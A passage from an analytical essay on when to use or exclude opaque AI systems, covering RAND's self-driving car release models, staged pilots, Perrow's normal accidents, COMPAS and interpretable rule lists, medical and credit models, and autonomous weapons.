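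All these calculations cover only failures that somebody has thought of, but opaque systems may also fail in other ways. *Climate Change* describes a proposal by Grant and Quiggin (2013) to treat precaution as a rule of thumb for choosing between an option whose consequences people understand well and one that depends heavily on unknown unknowns. The philosopher Hopster would likewise reserve the precautionary principle for realistic threats that cost-benefit analysis can't resolve. This condition is difficult to apply here, because nobody can judge whether a failure they haven't imagined is realistic. The best available evidence may be how often similar systems have surprised their developers.

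### The cost of waiting for better cars

Waiting until a system is nearly perfect can lead to many more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimated, under 500 sets of assumptions, how many people would die on American roads if regulators allowed self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In the long term, waiting for 75% or 90% never saved lives. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

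RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

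Little of the difference comes from the years when the cars are only slightly safer than people. If they drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 370 a year at the 2016 level. If they drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent 72%. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports the same pattern, with thousands of lives saved over the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Early release saves so many more lives mainly because people have 20 more years to replace their old cars, and because the model assumes that the new ones soon become excellent.

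That second assumption is open to doubt. Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when more of them are on the road, because developers learn from the extra miles. But most of those miles may involve situations the software already handles. A developer whose cars already meet the legal standard also has less reason to improve them, as Kalra pointed out in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

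The model also treats the cars' safety at release as known, although showing even a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 11 billion miles of driving. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. If regulators believe a car is 10% safer but it is actually 10% more dangerous, early release causes additional deaths until someone notices the error. And if a bad crash turns the public against the technology, the later gains may never come. For that reason, Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

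Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company and previously worked on Google's cars. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

Neither scenario occurred. Driverless cars first reached the public as taxis in a few cities, and Waymo's have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers. The model's central point still holds, because a safety standard should count the people who die while a better car is in development. The direction of this effect is much more reliable than the model's estimates of the number of deaths.

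### Pilots and withdrawal

The hospitals in the example could wait for decades because silent testing was harmless. Suppose instead that they can learn about the network only by using it. Experts think there is an even chance that the network is sound and will never fail. Otherwise it has a flaw that causes the systematic failure in 20% of years. The average *q* is 10%, so using the network would lead to 30 more deaths a year on average, and it seems the hospitals should refuse it.

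But this calculation leaves out what they would learn. A single failure would prove that the network was flawed, and they could withdraw it. They could also begin with a pilot covering a twentieth of the country's patients, where the network would save one life a year and a failure would kill 25 people. The table gives the average number of lives saved over 50 years. In every case, a failure during the pilot ends the pilot.

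| Policy | Harm stays local, withdrawal possible | Any failure kills 500, even in the pilot | No withdrawal after general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it everywhere at once | 300 | 300 | −1,500 |
| Seven-year pilot, then everywhere | 384 | 196 | 65 |

The pilot results in only about four lost lives on average, and it detects a flawed network 79% of the time. Seven years is the best length when harm is local and the hospitals can withdraw the network. A longer pilot would detect more flawed networks but would delay the benefits of a sound one.

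The middle column shows that if a failure spreads to everyone anyway, the pilot brings nearly all the danger and only a twentieth of the benefit, which makes it worse than immediate general use. Staged release therefore suits a system whose errors affect only the patients it treats, but it is much less useful for one that could, for instance, corrupt a database that every hospital shares.

An inspection that could reveal the flaw before anyone used the network would raise the total to 500, which is 116 lives more than with the pilot. That difference is the inspection's value of information in this example. Few real inspections are that reliable, but the calculation shows how research that makes a network easier to check can save lives even if it doesn't make the network more accurate.

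In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) separates two meanings of the word. A decision can be irreversible because it removes options that people might want later, or because it destroys something unique. The table covers only the first meaning. The deaths of patients killed by the network are irreversible in the second sense, even though the hospitals can withdraw it.

Delay also keeps options open, and Sunstein notes that US guidance to regulators long allowed them to defer a decision while they gathered data. The same guidance warned that delay has costs. A regulator would often need the missing information to compare the benefits and costs of delay properly.

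A larger pilot usually provides information faster. Kalra wrote in 2016 that 10,000 driverless cars, instead of 100, could drive the 275 million test miles in six weeks. But if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die over that distance. A regulator could increase the fleet in steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, though deaths from one increase might not be recorded until the next had begun.

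### What a single total hides

Suppose the dosing network saves 30 adults a year but kills 10 children, because its developers trained it mostly on adults. The net total is still 20 lives saved, so the calculations above don't change. But many people would object to saving adults in a way that kills children, especially if the developers could prevent those deaths by limiting the network to adults. An assessment should therefore report gains and losses for each group before adding them up.

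It also matters who agreed to the risk, since pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to share the street with a robotaxi. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists justice, rights and the ethics of imposing risks on others among the moral arguments for precaution, alongside arguments about rational choice. The Wingspread statement says decisions must include people who may be affected. Including them could help the hospitals discover the harm to children, though it wouldn't settle how to weigh it.

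Widespread use of one model can also make large losses of life more likely without changing the average number of deaths. Suppose 100 hospitals each built their own dosing network, and each network had a 4% yearly chance of a failure that kills five patients. On average, 20 patients would die each year. The average would be the same if the hospitals shared one network with a 4% yearly chance of a failure that kills 500. If the separate networks failed independently, 50 or more patients would die in only about 0.7% of years, whereas with the shared network 500 would die in 4% of years.

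Sharing a network also reduces the evidence about failures that would hit all its users together. If 100 hospitals use the same network for a year, they gain only one year of evidence about such a failure. Jang's insurance model allows for this dependence by giving each version of the driving software an effect on the crash rate that applies in every city. It also allows a version to do unusually well or badly in one city, but assumes that such differences are smaller than the shared effect.

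Errors by a shared model can also leave people with no alternative. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers, and their errors are independent, all three reject only one good borrower in 1,000. If they use the same model, all three reject 100 in 1,000. But the developer of a shared model can afford better testing and can repair a fault everywhere at once. Buyers could keep some of the protection that different models provide by having a second, independently built system check unusual cases.

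Benefits are often easier to count than harms, because developers choose a system to improve a particular outcome and then measure that outcome. The harms may be late, scattered or missing from the records, as with unnecessary cancer treatment or doctors' loss of skill. If the dosing network causes 12 uncounted deaths a year, its real yearly benefit is 8 lives and its break-even point is 1.6%. Under the uniform prior, the network could then be used after 61 clean years instead of 24.

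Public attention can be biased in the opposite direction. People can identify a patient killed by a wrong dose and see the family grieve, but they can't identify the 20 people who would have died without the network. RAND's article about waiting for perfect self-driving cars notes that people have little tolerance for mistakes by machines. The remedy for both biases is to look for the missing figure before deciding.

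### Perrow's case for abandoning some technologies

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a way to judge dangerous technologies by two features, without estimating the chance of failure. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Systems with both features will eventually have accidents that no safety device prevents, and adding safety devices can make the systems more complex.

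Perrow then considered how many people an accident could kill and how costly it would be to do without the technology. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted genetic engineering and some shipping, and kept but improved airliners and chemical plants. In the book's closing words, which CAIDA quotes, he wrote that catastrophes show that people should abandon some systems, redesign others whatever the short-run cost, and regulate the rest even though regulation is imperfect.

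The later evidence for Perrow's argument is mixed. An early review, *Beyond Body Counts*, took the argument to mean that a reactor meltdown would inevitably happen soon. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Perrow (2011) cited Fukushima as an example of the cascading disasters that his theory predicts. But in the same article he also blamed recent disasters on failed regulation and ignored warnings, which are problems people can correct without abandoning a technology.

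Other dangerous technologies have done better than the theory might suggest. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become much safer since 1984. Genetic engineering has caused no catastrophe. The Scientist's *And Grappling With Its Risks* reviews a book by Morone and Woodhouse, who asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophes in the United States. They expected to find that regulators had regulated badly, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process". Sunstein says nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which other writers had used as model cases for maximin, now look badly outdated as examples.

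Perrow's verdict on nuclear power also depended on what would replace it. His scheme covered accidents, so it left out the deaths that coal causes through air pollution in normal operation. A country that closed its reactors and burned more coal could lose more lives overall, even though it had removed the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" refers to accidents being an inevitable result of how the system is built, not to how often they happen. This makes the theory hard to test, because an accident every ten years and an accident every 10,000 years would both fit it. The dosing network is worth using only in the second case. Perrow's scheme therefore can't replace an estimate of *q*, and it is weak grounds for banning a technology whose benefits are large.

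It is more useful for deciding what to redesign, because engineers can often see how a failure would spread even when they can't say how likely it is. The hospitals could introduce each update at different times, give pharmacists an hour to question unusual doses, and fit a simple device that blocks dangerous ones. Psych Safety points out that such slack makes a system less efficient. If these measures reduced the yearly benefit from 20 lives to 15 but limited a failure to 50 deaths, the break-even point would rise from 4% to 30%. The cautious hospital that would have waited 74 years for the upper bound to fall far enough could then start using the network after nine.

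## The case for keeping opaque systems out of some decisions

Perrow sorted whole technologies into those worth keeping and those to abandon. Other writers would allow learned systems in general but keep opaque ones out of particular decisions, such as how long someone spends in prison. Their argument needs three premises:

- Weak validation: nobody can gather enough evidence that the system works for this use.
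- Grave errors: a mistake does serious harm, or the person it harms has no way to get it corrected.
- A workable alternative: people can make the decision acceptably well without the system.

If all of these hold, people should not use the system for that decision.

Opacity supports the argument's claims about validation and errors, but it isn't a premise. When nobody can follow a calculation, testers can judge it only by its results, and a person who can't see the reason for a decision can't point out a mistake in it. The same argument could rule out a transparent formula with no evidence behind it and allow an opaque system with good trial results.

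### Sentencing and the three-rule list

The usual example is COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its main version uses the answers to 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and whether a parent ever went to prison. It produces risk scores from 1 to 10 and labels those of 8 or above as high.

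Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compared COMPAS with a list of rules that the learning algorithm CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

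CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, a rule is kept only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most candidate lists without trying them, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions of reoffending with those of people recruited online, who read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the groups' pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did equally well.

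The comparison with lay people proved fragile. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the algorithm had beaten individuals and only tied with groups of 20. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under different conditions. In the original, participants learned after each guess whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and nearly half of the defendants had been rearrested.

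| Outcome in the Broward County data | People told the results | People not told | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for a violent crime (11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Predicting that nobody will commit a violent crime would also score 89%, so that score is less impressive than it looks. When few people reoffend, a better test is how well a method ranks offenders by risk. In records from another state, where people saw ten additional facts about each offender, the half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for LSI-R, a widely used checklist, and 80% for logistic regression.

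Statistical tools can predict reoffending better than untrained people, but none of these results shows that a tool has to be opaque. Logistic regression, whose formula anyone could print, matched or beat the existing tools. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of models that predict reoffending, also found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods. The case against opaque tools in sentencing therefore rests on the existence of a workable alternative. A court that chooses a complex or secret tool prevents the defendant from checking it, with no clear gain in accuracy.

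COMPAS is an imperfect example because it is opaque only in that its company keeps it secret. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company released it.

Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, the chance of at least one error among 130 answers is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For the three facts that the CORELS list uses, the chance is 3%. Many typing errors would not change a score, but a defendant who can't see the formula can't tell which ones would.

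### What the Loomis ruling allows

Eric Loomis, whose six-year sentence followed a high COMPAS score, argued that the secrecy of the formula denied him a fair hearing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument but ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must have other reasons that support the sentence. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the vote was 7–0 and that the developer had said he didn't design COMPAS for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

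The court saw no violation because Loomis's judge had relied on independent factors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. But if the score made no difference to the sentence, the judge gained nothing by consulting it, and if it did, Loomis could not examine the reasons behind it. Judges may still use the score for other matters, such as the conditions of probation, where a hidden error can also do harm.

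Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court also knew Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. A warning about this can make a judge more careful, but the judge still won't know whether the score is too high or too low. Finding out would take a local validation study, which a state can run without seeing the formula.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

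Banning opaque models from some decisions may sacrifice little accuracy. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions more by using the models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data, which is easier when people understand the model.

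*Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) gives a precise condition for the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If any model whose error is within a small margin of the best one is interpretable, choosing it increases error by no more than that margin. The increase is larger only when no model within the margin is interpretable. D'Amour and colleagues showed that very different models can score almost equally well, which makes it more likely that an interpretable one is among them, but developers have to check each case.

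Recent checks mostly favour interpretable methods. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On four of the datasets, logistic regression trailed XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, by between 0.015 and 0.149. On the other three it did far worse, and the largest gap was 0.358 against 0.974. *XNNTab* also introduced a new method, which it describes as fully interpretable. This method never trailed XGBoost by more than 0.064 and scored slightly higher on one dataset.

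Opaque models for tables have also improved. The strongest now include foundation models, which developers train on many tables in advance so that the models can make predictions about a new table without retraining. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports 82.87% average accuracy on 55 datasets for a version of such a model that shows how much weight each past case received, compared with 83.33% for the best opaque version. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) built an interpretable method that trails a newer foundation model by an average of 1.1 percentage points over 386 evaluations. Their method beat CatBoost, another method based on many trees, in 266 of them.

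A difference of 1.1 points would mean about 11,000 more mistakes in a million loan decisions, so whether it is small depends on the use. People also use the word "interpretable" more loosely now. Eisenberg and colleagues' method makes each prediction by adding up a visible contribution from every input, so a person can check the sum. But it calculates new weights for each case from similar past cases, and an opaque foundation model determines which cases are similar. A reviewer, unlike a neurologist using a seizure score, therefore can't read all the weights in advance.

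A developer has to try several interpretable methods before concluding that interpretability reduces accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help much in choosing one. The paper also cites Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That study tested modern additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results.

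Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stricter rule fits sentencing, but elsewhere regulators would first have to settle what counts as equal performance and who must search for the alternative. The weaker rule is worth adopting widely because it is inexpensive and would give buyers evidence they now lack. A seller could still put little effort into the interpretable model, so outsiders would need access to the data to build their own.

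None of this evidence covers images or open-ended language. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, for instance by having the network compare parts of a picture with stored examples. People can then see which parts the network compared, but they still can't follow how it judged them to be alike. Nobody has an alternative to general language models that has similar ability and whose whole calculation a person could follow.

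### Medicine: London and the reply

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required knowing how its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Patients need treatments that work, even if no one can explain them. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simple ones "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the risk. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes a similar view from Watson and colleagues, who think doctors have a duty to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

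Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors use its output well. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a small mistake, even when following the advice would give better results, and they do this more when they find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore save more lives than a more accurate opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues object to ranking accuracy first in every case, which they think could itself be a lethal prejudice, but they don't want to ban opaque systems.

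*Stop comparing spells* gives the example of two models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five measurements with a clear medical rationale and catches 75% of cases. The other uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. If 1,000 patients are about to have an arrest and staff act on 90% of the simple model's correct warnings, they respond in time to 675 patients (0.9 × 750). The opaque model does better only if staff act on more than about 79% of its correct warnings (675 ÷ 850). The choice therefore depends on how often staff act on each model's correct warnings, which accuracy tests don't measure.

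London's comparison with drugs is sound, but it supports only some opaque systems. Regulators accept aspirin and lithium because patients in trials got better, whereas very few authorised AI devices have been linked to a trial of that kind. Developers also keep updating their networks, while a drug's formula stays the same. The comparison does support systems like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial, which radiologists used successfully without being able to follow its reasoning.

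Hatherley and colleagues show that interpretability could help patients, but they cite no trial in which it did. Jabbour and colleagues found that pictures explaining a biased model's advice barely protected doctors from its errors. Those pictures were post-hoc explanations, so the result doesn't settle how doctors would use a model they could read in full. When doctors in the Nashville trial ignored the advice, they often had practical reasons that a clearer model would not have changed.

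There is better evidence that interpretability helps developers find faults before release. *Intelligible models for health care* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. One readable model contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. A neural network trained on the same records had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could check what else it had learned.

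Hospitals could settle the dispute for a given use by randomly assigning wards to the best interpretable model or the best opaque one and comparing death rates. If 5% of patients die with one model and 4.5% with the other, detecting the difference would take about 30,000 patients per group by the usual formula, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A smaller trial could test Hatherley and colleagues' explanation directly by measuring how often staff act on correct warnings and reject false ones. Until such trials exist, the argument for excluding opaque systems is weak wherever one has already helped patients in a trial, but much stronger where the only evidence is a high score on stored records and an interpretable model scores nearly as well.

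### Credit and the right to reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it isn't enough to tell applicants that their score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2022 that lenders must meet these requirements even if their model is too complex to explain. Agencies can withdraw such advice, and in April 2026 they loosened their guidance on banks' models, but only Congress can repeal the Act's requirement.

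With an additive score, a lender can work out the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose applicants who only just qualify average 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 20 for account age, and a refused applicant got 15, 28 and 18. The shortfalls are 25, 2 and 2, so the main reason is payment history. The official commentary on the regulation accepts this method.

The method fails when inputs interact. Suppose a network takes off 30 points if an applicant has both a recent missed payment and a high card balance, and nothing if they have only one. Removing either would restore all 30 points. The lender could attribute the loss to the missed payment, the balance or each of them equally, and nothing in the calculation determines which is right. The lender could honestly name both here, but a large network may have thousands of such interactions. Post-hoc methods divide up the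 points by their own rules, and Rudin warns that the resulting explanation may not match what the model calculated.

The right to reasons is separate from accuracy. A lender could predict repayment almost perfectly and still be unable to tell applicants why it refused them, while another could give honest, specific reasons for following a bad rule. Reasons do help accuracy in one way, because an applicant who hears that a missed payment counted against them can object if the lender recorded it by mistake. Applicants also learn from reasons what to change before they apply again.

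*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that when a decision matters a great deal to someone, the decision-maker owes them a justification out of respect for their interests. This is a reason to keep opaque systems out of some decisions even if doing so doesn't improve the results. The chapter gives the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Even if the coach applies the rule consistently, the runners can object that there is no good reason for it.

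Credit models are comparatively easy to validate, and a refused loan is usually less serious than a prison sentence. The main reason to keep opaque models out of lending decisions is therefore that applicants need to know why they were refused in order to get errors corrected. This applies to any model whose true reasons the lender can't state, however accurate the model is. Excluding an opaque model used only to detect fraud rings among existing accounts would need a different justification, because no applicant has been refused and needs an explanation.

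### Weapons with unpredictable effects

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will strike can't make sure that its attacks meet this requirement. The Committee also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting what the rest may target and where and when armed forces may use them.

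The case for keeping opaque systems out of some decisions rests mainly on weak validation. An army can't collect examples from its next war the way a hospital can collect scans that resemble next year's, and its enemy will try to make the conditions as unlike the tests as possible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how autonomy makes this worse. Suppose an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The error does no harm if a guard checks the video, but nobody can stop the attack if the same software controls a weapon that is out of radio contact.

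Wood and Rebera still think that soldiers can use such systems responsibly. They argue that well-trained people notice morally important details that nobody could write into a rule, such as a reason to spare someone whom the law would allow them to attack. In their view, officers can decide when to use a system if they have good judgment, know enough about what it does and have experience of its limits. They add that judgment is limited, so armed forces should save it for the decisions that need it most. US policy similarly requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

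This is a good answer for decisions that people make before launch. An officer can sensibly approve an opaque system that shoots down missiles over open sea, because there is little else for it to hit. But the answer is a poor one once a weapon is searching a town by itself. Judgment also depends on experience, and Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone can fully review the old version.

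The missile example also shows that the Committee's proposal doesn't cover every opaque weapon. Strict limits on place, time and targets can make a weapon's effects predictable even when nobody can follow its calculations. A simple mine can have unpredictable effects even though its mechanism is fully understood, because nobody knows who will step on it.

Governments often doubt that they can do without autonomous weapons, since a country that gives them up may face an enemy that doesn't. An international agreement would reduce that worry. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether it will be binding, and the United States and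 Russia have resisted binding rules.

### Stopping the most capable models

Some campaigners want to stop companies from building the most capable general models at all, rather than just keep them out of particular decisions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

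The claim that validation is weak is strongest here, because a general model has no fixed list of uses to test. If the leaders' warnings are right, the errors could also be as serious as any. But the warnings are evidence of what the leaders believe, and a court would still need reason to think the danger is real and that an order would reduce it. An order against five American companies would not bind developers elsewhere. People could keep using existing models, so a halt would leave today's benefits in place but delay any that better models might bring, for example in medicine.

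Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine how soon its effects arrive. They call for reforming institutions and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

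Their approach suits harms that arise from how institutions use AI. A legislature can keep language models out of sentencing without stopping anyone from building them, and a bank can keep staff who know how to assess loans when its software fails. The approach helps less with harms that spread before any institution can respond, or that society could not recover from. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely such harms are and how much warning there would be. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could shorten the warning, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Neither side has the kind of evidence that settled whether Epic's sepsis score worked, but better defences would be useful whichever is right.

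### Whether human judgment is any clearer

A common reply to these arguments is that people are opaque too. A judge can't trace the brain activity behind a sentencing decision. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If society accepts opaque judges and doctors, demanding more transparency from software seems unfair.

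*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that software should be compared with an organisation's decision process, not with a single human mind. Organisations that decide on loans or jobs usually set rules, keep records, ask for reasons and allow appeals, because they know that people are inscrutable and biased. Software that replaces part of this process should meet the same requirements. An appeal court, for example, can check whether a judge's written reasons support the sentence, even if they don't describe how the judge actually reached it.

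This answer works well for courts and banks, but less well for a radiologist who notices a shadow on a scan and can't say what makes it suspicious. Hospitals judge that skill by results, and they can judge a network the same way. The demand for reasons is stronger when a decision limits what someone may do or have than when everyone involved wants the same thing, such as finding a tumour.

People, unlike software, can also take responsibility. Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, argue that opaque systems make it hard to say who is to blame for an error, because the engineers didn't choose what the system learned and the user couldn't see how it reached its answer. They consider informed consent and compensation without proof of fault as solutions, but think both leave too much room for abuse. A law could make whoever uses the system pay for the harm it does. This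 would compensate victims and give users a reason to buy safer systems. But money is a poor remedy for years in prison, and the law wouldn't ensure that anyone found the error that put the victim there.

### What refusal costs

Refusing a useful system can kill people, as London says and the RAND study of self-driving cars found. But the harm depends on how much worse the replacement performs. In the cardiac arrest example, the opaque model catches 850 of 1,000 cases and the simple model catches 750, so a hospital that chooses the simple model misses 100 more. In sentencing, a short list of rules predicts about as well as COMPAS, so banning COMPAS would do almost no harm.

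No interpretable system can drive a car, so the alternative to an opaque one is a human driver. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so banning opaque systems would lead to more injuries on the kinds of street that record covers. Nobody yet knows how a ban would affect deaths on freeways, where Waymo has suspended its service.

The lack of evidence that makes an autonomous weapon's harms hard to predict also makes its benefits hard to estimate. Supporters sometimes say that these weapons could spare civilians whom frightened soldiers would shoot, and that may be true of some of them. But a precise estimate of the lives a weapon will save doesn't answer the objection that nobody can predict its mistakes, unless the estimate comes from tests that resemble the battlefield.

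### Readable models that are wrong

Replacing an opaque model with a readable one doesn't make the predictions correct. The formulas that matched COMPAS were wrong about roughly a third of defendants. They also predict arrests rather than crimes, and Fazelpour warns that the outcome a model predicts may be a poor substitute for the one people care about. Police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A three-rule list built on arrest records will repeat any bias in those records, though a defence lawyer can at least read the rules and point out the bias in court.

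Readers may also misunderstand a model that looks simple. *No silver bullet* points out that the path through a decision tree can include many conditions that made no difference to the answer. For example, a tree might check income, age and debt before refusing a loan, even though it would refuse anyone with that much debt. An applicant who reads the whole path might try to raise their income, which wouldn't help. Software can find the conditions that mattered, and for decision trees it can do so quickly and with a proof.

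Rudin's case for interpretable models in court counts against COMPAS and its opaque competitors. Whether judges should use any prediction of arrest at sentencing is a separate question. Even a perfectly readable formula would need a local study of which people it misclassifies before judges used it.
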